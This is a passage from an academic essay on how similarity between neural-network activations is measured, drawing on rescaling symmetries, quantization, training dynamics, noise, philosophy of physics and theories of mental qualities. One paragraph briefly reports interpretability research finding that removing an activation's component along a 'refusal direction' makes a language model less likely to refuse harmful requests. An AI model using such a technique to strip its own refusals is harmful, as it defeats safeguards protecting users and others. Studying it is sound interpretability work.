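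An analysis with several steps can lose invariance without anyone noticing. For example, SVCCA, a popular variant of CCA, first discards the directions with little variance. CCA alone is invariant under affine maps, but which directions SVCCA discards depends on scale. Most of the variance over a, b and c lies in unit 1 of the original two-unit network, but it shifts to unit 2 after we multiply that unit by 10. If SVCCA kept only one direction, it would keep a different one in each version of the network, even though both compute the same function, and the CCA step could not recover the discarded direction.

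Yao and colleagues also discuss work by Arditi and colleagues on why language models refuse harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues took the difference between two average activations. Adding this vector to an activation made the model more likely to refuse, and removing the activation's component along it made refusal less likely. Adding the vector requires a fixed scale because the effect depends on its length, while removing the component depends only on the vector's direction. Arditi and colleagues presented both results as evidence for a single refusal direction. According to Yao and colleagues, the results concern different kinds of object, so evidence about one doesn't automatically support a claim about the other.

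A researcher can satisfy the conditions on procedure and property by choosing a small enough group G, as long as it includes the symmetry group of the site. So Yao and colleagues measure the strength of a claim by the largest group under which it holds. If a finding holds under every affine map, reporting it only in terms of cosines makes it look more dependent on the coordinates than it is.

### The atomic inner product

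An alternative to choosing a metric to fit each claim is to add principles until only one metric remains. Hu and colleagues do this with the atomic inner product. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few basic vectors, called atoms, from a fixed set. They also require all atoms to be at right angles to one another and to have the same length.

Suppose first that there are as many atoms as dimensions, and make them the columns of a matrix D. The requirement on the inner product uᵀSv is

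DᵀSD = c²I

where c is the common length. Solving for S gives

S = c²(DDᵀ)⁻¹

So the atoms determine the inner product up to one overall factor. If we multiply all the activations by an invertible matrix A, the atoms become AD and S changes to compensate, so the distances stay the same. In the original two-unit network, we could take (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the atoms. After the rescaling, they become (1, 0) and (0, 10). S then gives differences in unit 2 a hundredth of their former weight in squared distances, so d(a, b) and d(a, c) are 1.41 and 2 again.

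But any set of linearly independent atoms satisfies the requirement under its own S, so the principles about angles and lengths don't determine the atoms. Only the assumption that each activation uses few atoms can do that, and it fixes at most their directions. We can halve an atom and double its coefficient in every sum without changing any activation or the number of atoms it uses. With atoms (1, 0) and (0, 0.5) in the original network, S gives unit 2 a weight of 4. The distance from a to b is then 2.24, and c becomes closer to a than b is.

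Hu and colleagues argue that atoms should have equal lengths because their numbering is arbitrary, which leaves no principled reason to treat them differently. This supports equal lengths under S, but it doesn't determine the atoms' lengths before S is calculated. The scale of the atoms is therefore arbitrary, as the scale of the units was. Sparse autoencoders commonly give each feature vector a Euclidean length of 1, but doing that here would bring back the metric that the atomic inner product was meant to replace.

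In practice, Hu and colleagues use many more atoms than dimensions, so the atoms can't all be at right angles. They keep the formula (DDᵀ)⁻¹ and require only that different atoms have small inner products. With 10,000 atoms in 1,000 dimensions, for example, the average squared length of an atom under this formula is 0.1, and the lengths can differ. The derivation that selected S no longer applies, so the formula is now only a definition of S. The formula also whitens the atoms, so Golechha and colleagues' objection to the causal inner product applies here too.

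The experiments give the measure some independent support. Hu and colleagues used it to score how distinguishable sparse autoencoder features are, and found that higher-scoring features tended to have clearer and more consistent meanings. This suggests that the atomic inner product is useful for finding interpretable features, but it doesn't show that another inner product would misrepresent the network.

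Their case against the Euclidean inner product also assumes that every invertible linear map of the activations only redescribes the same network. That is a reasonable choice of G for claims about linear structure. But in a residual stream with RMSNorm, most of these maps can't be undone by any change of weights within the architecture, so their argument doesn't show that Euclidean angles are arbitrary there.

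### Whether this only relabels assumptions

A sceptic may object that this settles nothing, because researchers already choose inner products and measures, and they are still making a choice when they call it "G".

Yao and colleagues respond by citing the dispute over the causal inner product. Because Park, Choe and colleagues stated which inner product they used, Golechha and colleagues could show that it made even unrelated categories look perpendicular. The two sides could then argue about whether that inner product supported the conclusion. This would have been much harder if Park, Choe and colleagues had said only that concepts were "geometrically separate".

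The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that models trained in different ways converge on a shared representation, is a stronger example because its truth depends on which maps count as redescriptions. If all invertible linear maps count, any two models agree exactly on a sample with no more inputs than units, as long as each model's activations are linearly independent. If only isometries count, the models must agree on absolute distances. Yao and colleagues think models with different widths and objectives generally can't do this. Most tests use measures that are invariant under similarities, and in that form the hypothesis is neither trivially true nor bound to fail. So researchers who don't state G could agree about every measurement and still disagree about whether representations converge.

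The objection is right that the specification often leaves several measures for a given claim, although it rules out some. After an ungated GELU, for example, it allows both Euclidean and city-block distance. A researcher has to choose between them on other grounds, such as how well each predicts the network's errors.

Some claims are also too vague to determine a class. "The network represents dogs and wolves as alike" could mean that the two produce similar outputs, that a linear probe trained on one also responds to the other, or that their activations are close relative to the spread of a particular sample. In the two-unit network, b is closer to a if we compare outputs, but c is closer if we compare standardized activations. These results don't contradict each other, but a researcher who reports one has to say which question it answers.

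## Whether two networks with the same outputs are the same network

A claim about "the network" can also be unclear about which network it covers. In the original two-unit network, b is nearer than c to a in Euclidean distance, but c is nearer after we multiply unit 2 by 10. If these are two versions of one network, we can't use the distances to determine how it represents the three inputs, whereas two different networks may each represent the inputs in their own way. Much of the disagreement between the five views is about whether the original and rescaled networks are the same network.

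### Three standards of sameness

Two networks are the same by the first standard if they give the same output for every input. Karasan's objection to parallel analysis relies on this standard.

The original and rescaled networks meet this standard. So does a deeper network that sorts the two units' values before adding them, which it can do with ReLUs because

max(h₁, h₂) = h₂ + ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

min(h₁, h₂) = h₁ − ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

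Adding the larger value to the smaller gives the same sum as before, so the outputs are still 3, 3 and 5. But after the sorting step, a and b both have the activation (2, 1), so the distance between them at that layer is zero.

The second standard also requires the two networks to compute their outputs by the same steps. The sorting network compares two numbers, which the original never does, so it is a different network. The rescaled network is harder to classify. We could say that unit 2 performs the same step in both versions and only expresses the result on another scale, or that copying a number and multiplying it by 10 are different steps. The same problem comes up when 100 units replace one. The standard lacks a rule for which differences between steps count.

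By the third standard, two networks are the same only if they contain the same numbers and process them in the same way, so the rescaled network is different from the original. It stores 10 and 0.1 where the original stores 1 and 1.

The first standard supports the sceptic about hidden distances. It also supports the view that the outputs supply the metric, because the original, rescaled and sorting networks have only their outputs in common. The second gives some support to the view that the architecture supplies the metric. If the network divides a vector by its length as one of its steps, as it does with RMSNorm, then lengths and angles are part of the computation. The third supports the view that training supplies the metric, because training produced the stored numbers. Someone who chooses the metric to fit the claim can use whichever standard suits what the claim is about.

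The third standard fixes the activations but not the matrix G, so either b or c can still be nearer to a, depending on G. To prefer one distance to another, we need a process that depends on that distance. Rounding, further training and noise are candidates, because each can make networks with equal outputs behave differently.

### Rounding

Developers often quantize a model, which means storing its numbers less precisely to save memory. A common 4-bit scheme rounds each entry of a vector to a whole number of steps between −7 and 7, where one step is the vector's largest absolute value divided by 7. One very large entry therefore makes the rounding coarser for all the others.

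In the original two-unit network, b = (1, 2) is rounded in steps of 0.29. The 2 is exactly seven steps, but the 1 falls halfway between two levels, so the output becomes 2.86 or 3.14 instead of 3. The same happens to a. In the rescaled network, b = (1, 20) is rounded in steps of 2.86, so the 1 rounds to 0 and the output falls to 2. For a = (2, 10), the step is 1.43, so the 2 rounds to 1.43 and the output is 2.43. The two networks no longer have the same outputs, and the rescaled one no longer gives the same output for a and b.

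Rotations can also change the rounding error. If we round (10, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7) to 4 bits per entry, the three small entries become zero, and the rounded vector is 1.21 away from the original. If we first rotate the vector to (6.05, 4.65, 4.65, 4.65), the error is only 0.57. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) used rotations to store a whole language model in 4 bits per number, including its activations and its cache of keys and values. The 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 kept 99% of its accuracy on a set of tasks. Its perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse, rose by at most 0.47.

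Rotations that don't affect a network's outputs at full precision can give very different results once its numbers are rounded. In *SpinQuant*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) made 100 versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, each with a different random rotation, and rounded the weights and activations to 4 bits. The best version scored 13 percentage points higher than the worst on tests of common-sense reasoning. They then trained the rotation while keeping the original weights fixed. A model with the trained rotation, a 4-bit cache and additional rotations applied as it runs had an average score of 64.0, compared with 66.9 at full precision.

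In *GaugeQuant*, Bento and Seabra (2026) learn the rotation while the model is still training. They penalize large activations in the rotated coordinates, and this penalty changes only the rotation. With 4-bit weights, the same LLaMA-2 model had a perplexity of 5.45 with this method, compared with 11.16 for the original model and 13.22 for one with the same extra training but no rotation. At full precision, both models with extra training had a perplexity of 4.08. But Bento and Seabra measured perplexity on a single passage of 2,048 tokens, and the method didn't improve LLaMA-2's accuracy on reasoning tasks. One of their rotations also comes after a nonlinearity, where earlier weights can't absorb it, so the model needs an extra multiplication. That makes it a different network by the second standard, even before rounding.

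These results are poor evidence that raw distances matter. All 100 of Liu and colleagues' rotations preserve every Euclidean distance and cosine in the residual stream, so those distances can't explain the 13-point difference. The effect of rounding depends on how large the entries are along each axis. Someone who adopts the third standard because of quantization therefore has to distinguish networks with the same raw distances.

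A defender of the first standard can also reply that the rounded networks compute different functions, so they were never a counterexample. Moreover, some changes of scale cause no rounding differences on ordinary hardware, because computers usually store a number as a few significant digits and a power of 2. If we multiply unit 2 by 8 and divide its outgoing weight by 8, only the powers of 2 change, so the outputs stay exactly the same unless some number becomes too large or too small to store. A factor of 8 is enough to reverse both the Euclidean and the cosine rankings of b and c.

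### Further training

Equal networks can also learn differently. Call the incoming weight of each unit w and its outgoing weight v. For positive inputs, the output depends only on the two products p = vw, which are both 1 in the original and rescaled networks. Suppose we take one step of gradient descent to raise the output for a, with a small learning rate η and a loss that falls by 1 for every 1 that the output rises. Then v changes by ηwx and w by ηvx, where x is the unit's input, so

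change in p ≈ w(ηwx) + v(ηvx) = η(w² + v²)x

For unit 2, w = s and v = 1/s, which gives η(s² + 1/s²)x₂. The factor in brackets is 2 when s = 1 and 100.01 when s = 10, so the rescaled unit learns 50 times as fast. With η = 0.001, the functions after one step are approximately

original: f(x) = 1.004x₁ + 1.002x₂

rescaled: f(x) = 1.004x₁ + 1.100x₂

We trained only on a, but the outputs for b and c rise too:

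| Network | Rise for a | Rise for b | Rise for c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| Rescaled | 0.108 | 0.204 | 0.116 |

The original network generalizes more from a to c, and the rescaled one generalizes more from a to b. This is easiest to see if we train only the outgoing weights, because the rise for another input is then η times the dot product of its activation with a's. These dot products are 4 for b and 9 for c in the original network, and 202 for b and 108 for c in the rescaled one.

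This is the strongest support for raw similarity from any of the three processes, because the activations as stored, with G equal to the identity, determine how the network generalizes. But it supports the dot product rather than Euclidean distance or cosine. By the dot product, c is more similar to a than a is to itself, because a's dot product with itself is 5, which is less than its dot product with c.

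The effect of rescaling on learning speed also depends on the learning rule. Under the simplified version of Adam from earlier, every weight moves by the same amount η, so unit 2's product changes by η(s + 1/s). The rescaled unit then learns about 5 times as fast instead of 50. Natural-gradient methods use the Fisher information to correct each step, so in principle the rescaling doesn't affect them.

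Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, measured the effect in trained transformers. Multiplying an attention head's queries by c and dividing its keys by c leaves every output the same, but it divides the gradient for the query weights by c and multiplies the gradient for the key weights by c. Kim rescaled the heads of text classifiers this way and checked that no prediction changed. In 66 single-layer tests, a gradient step then changed the products that matter to the output 10 to 23 times as much as it did before the rescaling.

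Engineers also use the size of a head's gradient to decide which heads to remove from a model. In the median test, only one of the three heads with the largest gradients stayed in the top three after rescaling. In the most extreme case, Kim removed 22 heads from a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Four of the 22 heads chosen using gradients differed between the original and rescaled versions. Removing the heads chosen from the rescaled version left the model with 94.84% accuracy. Removing those chosen from the original, which had the scale that training produced, left it with 50.92%, close to guessing. When Kim instead ranked heads by switching each one off and measuring the effect on the output, both versions gave the same top three in all 66 tests.

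The rescalings were larger than one would normally find. In eight public models, Kim needed factors of only 0.837 to 1.077 to balance the paired weights. But even mild rescaling of the values and output weights changed which heads were chosen, and the accuracy of those choices differed by about 18 percentage points on two tasks and by less than one point on another.

Kim concludes that raw gradients aren't properties of the function a network has learned. The same results bear on van Nierop's claim that the extra parameters behind such symmetries are a truly redundant description. Van Nierop argues that removing them doesn't close off any path to a good solution. These parameters still affect how the function changes at the next training step, so they are redundant only once the network has stopped learning, though van Nierop may be right about which solutions training can reach.

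### Noise

Suppose each unit receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, whatever the unit's scale. Since unit 2's outgoing weight is 1/s, its noise is divided by s when it reaches the output. The output then has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1/s²), which is 1.41 in the original network and 1.005 in the rescaled one. The average outputs are still equal, but the rescaled network is more reliable.

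Noise also provides a unit for distance, which is the noise's standard deviation. In the original network, the activations for inputs a and b are 1.41 standard deviations apart, so someone who sees only the noisy activations can guess which input produced them with at most 76% accuracy. In the rescaled network, they are 10.05 standard deviations apart, and the best possible guess is wrong less than once in a million times.

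Neuroscientists use this to measure how well a group of brain cells can distinguish two stimuli. They present each stimulus many times and record slightly different responses each time. The average responses play the role of activations, and the variation around them gives a noise covariance matrix N. If the noise is about the same for every stimulus, the discriminability d′ of two average responses u and v is given by

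d′(u, v)² = (u − v)ᵀN⁻¹(u − v)

This resembles whitened distance, except that N describes how responses vary when the stimulus stays the same, while Σ describes how they vary across inputs. So d′ doesn't depend in the same way on which stimuli the researchers included.

Discriminability does depend on how the noise in different cells is related. If the noise in our two units had a correlation of 0.8, the discriminability of a and b in the original network would rise from 1.41 to 3.16. Going from a to b lowers one unit's activation and raises the other's, and noise that mostly moves both units in the same direction rarely produces that change.

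Discriminability (d′) distinguishes two changes that look the same in a table of activations and increase raw distance by the same amount. If a researcher increases the amplifier gain on one cell tenfold, the differences in its recorded response and the noise both grow tenfold, so d′ stays the same. If the cell itself responds 10 times as strongly and the noise doesn't grow, d′ rises.

When the noise is normally distributed with a fixed covariance, N⁻¹ is the Fisher information of the noisy activation. The noise therefore gives a hidden layer the same kind of metric that next-token probabilities give a language model's final layer.

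An ordinary artificial network has no such noise in its hidden layers. It produces the same activations each time it runs on the same input, apart from rounding differences on some hardware. N is therefore zero and has no inverse, and any two different activations are perfectly distinguishable, however close they are. A researcher can add noise, but then has to choose N. Choosing equal, independent noise for every unit makes N⁻¹ a multiple of the identity, so the researcher has assumed the G that the noise was supposed to justify.

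Noise inside a network can give a unit's scale a meaning only if the noise stays the same size when that scale changes. An analogue chip with a fixed level of electrical noise would be an example. Dropout, a common training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero, doesn't meet this condition. If we multiply a unit's activation by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, dropping the unit causes a disturbance 10 times as large, but the smaller weights cancel the increase exactly.

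### The argument from symmetry in physics

Philosophers of physics have a similar argument about the physical world. In Newton's theory of gravity, we can add the same velocity to every object in the universe without breaking any law or changing any distance between objects. Many conclude that there is no such thing as absolute velocity, only velocity relative to something else. Dasgupta (2016), in *Symmetry as an Epistemic Notion (Twice Over)*, reconstructs the reasoning roughly as follows:

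1. Certain laws are the complete laws of motion for our world.
2. Some feature varies under the symmetries of those laws.
3. So we can't detect that feature.
4. We should do without features that we can't detect, so we have reason to think this one isn't real.

A sceptic about raw distances could make the same argument with function-preserving changes of weights in place of the symmetries and raw distance in place of absolute velocity. The third step is the problem, because anyone with access to a network's weights can calculate its activations, whereas nobody can detect absolute velocity by any means. The sceptic can say only that we can't detect the distances *from the outputs*, which assumes the first standard of sameness.

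*The Epiphenomena Argument for Symmetry-to-Reality Inference* (Baker, 2022) gives a different reason to reject quantities that vary under symmetries: they don't affect how the other quantities change over time. This reason fits a finished network better, since rescaling unit 2 never affects its outputs, but it doesn't fit a network in training, where the scale of unit 2 determines how fast the function changes.

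Earman (2023), in *Evaluating the Symmetry to Reality Inference*, thinks the inference is well motivated only for what physicists call gauge symmetries, where treating the varying quantities as real would make the theory indeterministic. Several papers on neural networks borrow the word "gauge", but treating the varying quantities in a network as real does not make it indeterministic, because the weights and the input together determine every activation.

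*Invariance, Interpretation, and Motivation* (Møller-Nielsen, 2016) argues that even in physics, a symmetry only motivates us to look for a clear account of what the equivalent descriptions have in common. Until we have one, we aren't entitled to drop the quantity that varies. For absolute velocity, physicists found such an account in a version of spacetime that defines acceleration but not absolute velocity. A sceptic can offer something similar for the two-unit network by listing only the products vw, without the separate weights. That list fully describes the function, but not how the network would learn or respond to noise of a fixed size.

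The main objection to the argument is that a symmetry can connect situations that are plainly different. Belot's *Symmetry and Equivalence* (2013) gives the example of a weight on a spring, whose position at time t is A cos t + B sin t. The equation of motion has symmetries that change A and B, and one of them turns a motionless weight into one that moves back and forth. In *Implicit and Formal Symmetries*, Murgueitio Ramírez (2026) also mentions symmetries that relate a planet's circular orbit to an elongated one. He proposes treating two solutions related by a symmetry as equivalent only if they have no measurable differences, and argues that we can't use the symmetry itself to decide what is measurable.

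By that test, the original and rescaled networks are different, because an engineer can read off their activations. But the test establishes only that the activations are real. Being able to compute the Euclidean distance between them doesn't make that distance the right measure of similarity.

The comparison with physics is weakest where it treats two sets of weights as two descriptions of one thing. An engineer can store the original and rescaled networks on the same disk, run both and delete one. A length in metres and the same length in centimetres can't exist side by side in this way, because there is only one length. In *Arguments from scientific practice in the debate about the physical equivalence of symmetry-related models*, Luc (2022) distinguishes models of part of the world from models of the whole world. Two symmetry-related models of a part can represent different situations,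 because the part may stand in different relations to things outside it. This reason doesn't apply to models of the whole world, because nothing is outside it.

In the standard example, Galileo's ship, no experiment in a closed cabin can show whether the ship is still or moving steadily, as Greaves and Wallace (2011) explain in *Empirical consequences of symmetries*. But the motion is real, and anyone can detect it by looking at the shore through a window. Similarly, a network is only part of a larger system, and the optimizer, the rounding scheme and any source of noise are outside the network.

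We can extend the rescaling to learning rates, noise and rounding. Suppose we multiply unit 2 by 10 as before, multiply the learning rate of its incoming weight by 100, divide the learning rate of its outgoing weight by 100, and make its noise and rounding step 10 times as large. The two systems then have the same outputs, learn the same function at every step of gradient descent and make the same errors. The scale of unit 2 is therefore like a velocity, which we can detect only relative to something else, such as the noise or the learning rates. In a network that has finished learning and runs without noise or coarse rounding, nothing that affects its behaviour provides such a reference.

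## What theories of mental qualities need from a similarity structure

According to some theories in philosophy and neuroscience, the way red looks depends on its position among the other colours, close to orange and far from green. Suppose such a theory measured closeness by the Euclidean distance between activations, and the two-unit network had mental qualities. Rescaling unit 2 would then change those qualities, although the network would respond to every input as before. Even if the network could also report which inputs seemed alike, we could keep its reports the same by adjusting the weights that produce them. A theory of this kind therefore has to use a similarity structure that such changes don't alter, or explain how a quality can change when the system that has it could never report the difference.

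### Building a quality space from discriminations

Quality-space theory identifies a mental quality by its place in a space of related qualities. The philosophers Austen Clark and David Rosenthal have each developed the theory since the early 1990s. In *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, Rosenthal (2025) constructs this space from just noticeable differences (JNDs). Two stimuli differ by one JND if a person can tell them apart but couldn't if they were physically any closer. Experimenters determine this statistically, for example by counting two stimuli as distinguishable if the person reports a difference in half of the trials.

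For example, a person is given five shuffled grey cards, P, Q, R, S and T, which are evenly spaced in brightness. The person compares every pair and can't tell the cards apart in four cases: P and S, S and Q, Q and T, and T and R.

1. P and R each match only one other card, so they are at the ends.
2. Following the matches from P gives the order P, S, Q, T, R.
3. P and S look the same side by side, but they have different places in the order, because the person can tell P from Q and can't tell S from Q.
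4. The closest card to P that the person can tell apart from it is Q, and the next such step leads from Q to R. So Q is one JND from P, and R is two.

An experimenter knows from the cards which end is lighter, though the comparisons don't show it. Rosenthal would work outward from one stimulus in this way, changing it physically as little as possible at each step. For colour, the steps lead in several directions, so the space needs several dimensions.

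So far this is a space of stimuli. Rosenthal then argues that a person can tell two stimuli apart only if they produce different mental qualities, so a map of the discriminable stimuli is also a map of the qualities. He measures the similarity of two qualities only by the number of just noticeable differences between the corresponding stimuli. Since a card can match two others that don't match each other, the qualities overlap, and Rosenthal represents them as tiny regions of the space rather than points.

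This construction uses discriminations rather than distances between internal states, so two systems that make the same discriminations have the same quality space, whatever their units, scales or number of neurons. Suppose the two-unit network can respond only through its output, and two outputs must differ by at least 1 to count as different. Then c is two JNDs from a, while a and b occupy the same place in the quality space, although their activations differ. Rescaling unit 2 or replacing it with copies doesn't change the quality space, just as it doesn't change the output-based metrics.

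We chose the threshold of 1, however. In people, noise in the nervous system helps set the threshold, but a network without noise could in principle use any difference in output, no matter how small. A language model that picks its words at random according to their probabilities gives varying answers, so an experimenter could measure its JNDs over repeated trials, but the result would depend on the setting that controls how random the choice is.

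### Judgements of similarity

In *Sensory Qualities* (1993), Clark objected to measuring similarity by the number of JNDs, because the difference between two barely discriminable stimuli isn't always the same size. The alternative is to collect many judgements of the form "the first is more like the second than the third". Multidimensional scaling then arranges points so that the distances between them fit these judgements as well as possible. Rosenthal accepts this as a practical shortcut, since testing every JND would take far too long, but not as an account of what the qualities are.

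One problem is that the similarity judgements could be introspective. Experimenters can control which stimulus they present but not which quality it produces, so they can't check introspective reports independently. Rosenthal criticizes Clark's *A Theory of Sentience* (2000) for defining the space by similarities among the qualities themselves, without mentioning stimuli. Rosenthal also cites experiments in which people matched colours more slowly and less accurately when matching how the colours looked to them than when matching the objects' own properties.

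In his 1993 book, Clark instead borrowed a proposal from the philosopher W. V. Quine that needs no introspection. Under this proposal, stimulus A is more similar to B than to C if a response learned for A carries over to B but not to C. Rosenthal objects that this relation doesn't cover all stimuli, and that different kinds of response would probably carry over differently.

When we trained the two-unit network for one step on a, the original version generalized more to c and the rescaled version more to b. By a graded form of Quine's test, the two versions therefore have different similarity structures, even though they make exactly the same discriminations before training. A supporter of the test would have to say that a creature's present qualities depend partly on how it would learn. That isn't absurd, but it is a much stronger claim than saying that qualities depend on what the creature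 can tell apart.

### Distances between patterns of brain activity

Many neuroscientists use internal distances. According to Fleming and Shea (2024), in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, a core claim of this research is that the distance between patterns of neural activity can explain subjective similarity. Researchers usually test this claim by correlating the distances between brain responses with similarity judgments.

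For example, researchers can use a linear formula to decode which colour a person is seeing from activity in either of two visual areas, V1 and V4. But only the activity in V4 reflects the similarities in colour quality space, which suggests that V4 and not V1 is part of the basis of conscious colour experience.

Applying an invertible linear map to V1 activity would leave the same colours decodable. If the recordings have more channels than there are colours, and the average activity patterns for the colours are linearly independent, some such map would also give V1 the same distances between colours as V4. The inference therefore requires a reason to prefer the distances in the recorded coordinates.

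Noise can provide a distance measure. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, if researchers first transform the responses so that the noise is equal in every direction, the distances between them capture the information available to any linear readout. This is the discriminability measure from the previous section, and it has no direct equivalent in a network without noise.

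Fleming and Shea leave the choice of distance open. They define dissimilarity as something that may or may not be a metric, and note that distances could come from a geometric space or from the links in a graph. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, explore measures that rely less on exact distances, because they want a description that ignores differences between individual brains that don't affect computation. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues raise a separate problem with correlating distance tables, showing how researchers who compare primate vision with artificial networks this way could draw incorrect inferences about mechanism and so reach contradictory findings.

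Fleming and Shea distinguish two claims about how a quality space affects experience. On the "instantiated relations" view, a person experiences only the relations between qualities that actually occur, such as the relation between the red and the orange now in view. On the "whole-structure" view, what red is like depends on the entire space, so losing a distant region would change what red is like even if the activity pattern for red stayed the same.

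These views require different things of a distance. Whitened distance, for instance, depends on which other inputs are in the sample. That would be a defect on the instantiated relations view, but on the whole-structure view we should expect something like it. However, whitened distance also depends on how often each input appears in the sample, and it would be strange if red looked different to someone because an experimenter had shown more greens.

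### Fodor and Lepore's challenge to Churchland

Anyone who identifies qualities or meanings by their position among activations also has to explain how two individuals can share them. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that the closeness of two activations captures the similarity of their meanings. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in *Holism* (1992) that positions in two spaces are comparable only if the spaces have the same dimensions. They added that deciding whether two dimensions mean the same thing raises the problem of sameness of meaning again.

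Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that we can compare two networks without matching their dimensions. If both networks receive the same stimuli, we can calculate the distance between every pair of activations in each network and correlate the two lists of distances. The networks may have different numbers of units, and it doesn't matter what any unit stands for.

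They tested this on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The data for each sample were measurements of light at 12 wavelengths, which they encoded in four ways to imitate species with different senses:

- as 12 decimal numbers;
- as 96 binary digits;
- as bumps of activity, with five units for each measurement;
- as the sample's three-digit number in the collection, which listed the samples by colour.

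The five networks trained on each encoding all had three hidden units but started from different weights. Hidden distances correlated above 0.87 between networks trained on the same encoding. Between networks trained on different encodings, the correlations were above 0.8 for the first three encodings and somewhat lower with the numbered samples.

A second experiment varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10. The networks with one or two failed to learn. Among the rest, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934 for both the light measurements, which now covered 61 wavelengths, and the numbered samples. The hidden distances correlated at only 0.232 and 0.333 with the distances between the inputs, so the networks hadn't just copied their inputs. But correlations between the two encodings fell to about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training.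 That weakens their conclusion that different species can have similar spaces, because the agreement across encodings seems to depend on how long the networks train.

The high correlations may also reflect little more than the five categories. Suppose each network puts all samples of one colour at a single point, and that the distances between these five points average 1 and typically vary by 0.2. About a fifth of all pairs of samples then have distance 0. Even if the distances between different colours are completely unrelated in two networks, the overall correlation is

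0.16 / (0.16 + 0.8 × 0.2²) ≈ 0.83

where 0.16 is the variance that comes from the gap between same-colour and different-colour pairs. So two networks could correlate at 0.83 even if red is closest to purple in one and closest to green in the other. For a theory of colour qualities, those are exactly the relations that matter. Townsend (2023) extended the method to networks that recognize faces and found that the relations between categories can indeed vary from one network to another.

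### Rescaling and the measure of Laakso and Cottrell

Laakso and Cottrell note that their measure ignores translation, rotation, reflection and uniform scaling. Unequal scaling is missing from the list. In the two-unit network, the distances are

| Version | a to b | a to c | b to c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1.41 | 2 | 3.16 |
| Unit 2 multiplied by 10 | 10.05 | 2 | 10.44 |

The correlation between the two rows is only 0.23, although both versions compute the same function. By this measure, two colour-naming networks that always gave the same names could represent colours quite differently.

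This may undermine other parts of their answer, but it doesn't undermine their experimental claim that training tends to produce similar distances, because a rescaling that training never produced isn't evidence against that claim. If their hidden units were sigmoids, as was usual at the time, later weights couldn't have undone a rescaling. Copying a unit would still have changed the distances without changing the outputs, and their larger networks had room for copies. But the average of 0.934 suggests that training didn't lead to many such distortions.

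But these theories also define sameness of content by distance: two points in different spaces represent the same thing if and only if they have the same distance relations to other points. A rescaling is a problem for this definition even if it is only possible and never carried out. If the original and rescaled networks have different contents, the difference has no effect on what either network does with those contents. If they have the same contents, the definition is wrong.

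We could keep the criterion by using a distance that rescaling doesn't change, but the obvious replacements lose information about similarity. For example, distances between outputs are the same for any two networks that name colours perfectly. But a perfect output here is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the other four, so any two different categories are √2 apart. Red is then no closer to purple than to green, and all reds are identical. The networks agree because the task preserves only whether two colours belong to the same category.

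Whitened distance keeps more structure, since a layer of three units can't put 627 samples at equal distances. Copying a unit also doesn't change the distances if we discard directions with no variance. But the distances depend on the collection of samples, so two people who had seen different ranges of colours might count as having different qualities for the same red.

Fodor and Lepore (1999) were unpersuaded for other reasons. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, they report that Churchland considered the experiment a decisive answer to their challenge, but they reply that he confuses neural dimensions, which correspond to neurons, with semantic dimensions, which correspond to properties that matter to a concept. Suppose you and I agree on how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but you think rocks are more alive than turtles. Our concepts match on three dimensions, yet it is doubtful that they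 are similar. A method for matching brain states across brains of different sizes doesn't help decide whether they are.

Fodor and Lepore also point out that dimensions can have different weights. You and I may agree that literacy matters in assessing both philosophers and engineers, but you may think it matters more for engineers while I think it matters more for philosophers. They ask for a principle that would determine how similar our concepts are in such a case, which in the terms used here amounts to asking for the diagonal of G.

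Churchland's geometrical argument, as they quote it, also presupposes an answer to that question. He says that if two spaces with different numbers of dimensions contain solids of the same shape, we can compare the solids directly. But shape depends on the metric. In the two-unit network, rescaling changes the angle at a between the directions to b and c from 135 to 96 degrees.

Their remaining objection matters less for mental qualities. They argue that similarity of meaning can't replace sameness of meaning, because being in a coma is quite similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" isn't true if Nixon is in a coma. A theory of how red looks doesn't have to specify when sentences are true, as a theory of meaning does, so it could rely on similarities alone, provided it can specify which ones count.

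### Newman's objection

One response to the trouble with distances is to keep only structure that survives a very wide class of transformations. The mathematician Max Newman identified the limit of this strategy in 1928, in a reply to Bertrand Russell's argument that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman's objection rests on a theorem, which Votsis quotes in *Is Structure Not Enough*, that the members of any collection with the right number of members stand in some system of relations with any structure we like.

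For example, some relation among any five distinct activations in a network has the same structure as the matches among the five grey cards. We can number the activations for five unrelated words from 1 to 5 and define a relation that holds between 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5. In logic, a relation is just a set of such pairs, so this one exists, and it has the same structure as the matches. We therefore learn only the number of activations from the claim that such a relation exists.

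If we treat every invertible map as a mere redescription, only the number of distinct activations for a given set of inputs remains, so the quality space is lost. Allowing only invertible linear maps can have the same result, even though they look much less drastic. In a layer of 4,096 units, for instance, a linear whitening map would normally make Laakso and Cottrell's 627 colour samples equally distant from one another.

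Kleiner, in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, applies Newman's objection to theories that attribute a mathematical structure to experience. With people, we can explain which relation we mean by giving examples, such as orange looking more like red than like green. Kleiner argues that this doesn't work for nonhuman systems, including large language models, because they have no suitable language or don't use language as we do. A theory can then specify the structure only abstractly, so the objection fully applies.

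Integrated information theory is Kleiner's main example. Its algorithm calculates a complex structure for any system in a given state, and the theory identifies this structure with what the system experiences. But the theory doesn't specify which experienced relations correspond to the mathematical ones. If it requires only that suitable relations exist, its claim about structure constrains nothing except the number of elements.

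The usual reply is that the relations must be real, not just sets of pairs that someone has listed. Philosophers disagree about what makes a relation real. Kleiner reports that Holger Lyre follows Russell in appealing to certain relations of space and time, which the sense organs carry over from the world into the brain, while David Chalmers favours requiring the relations to be natural.

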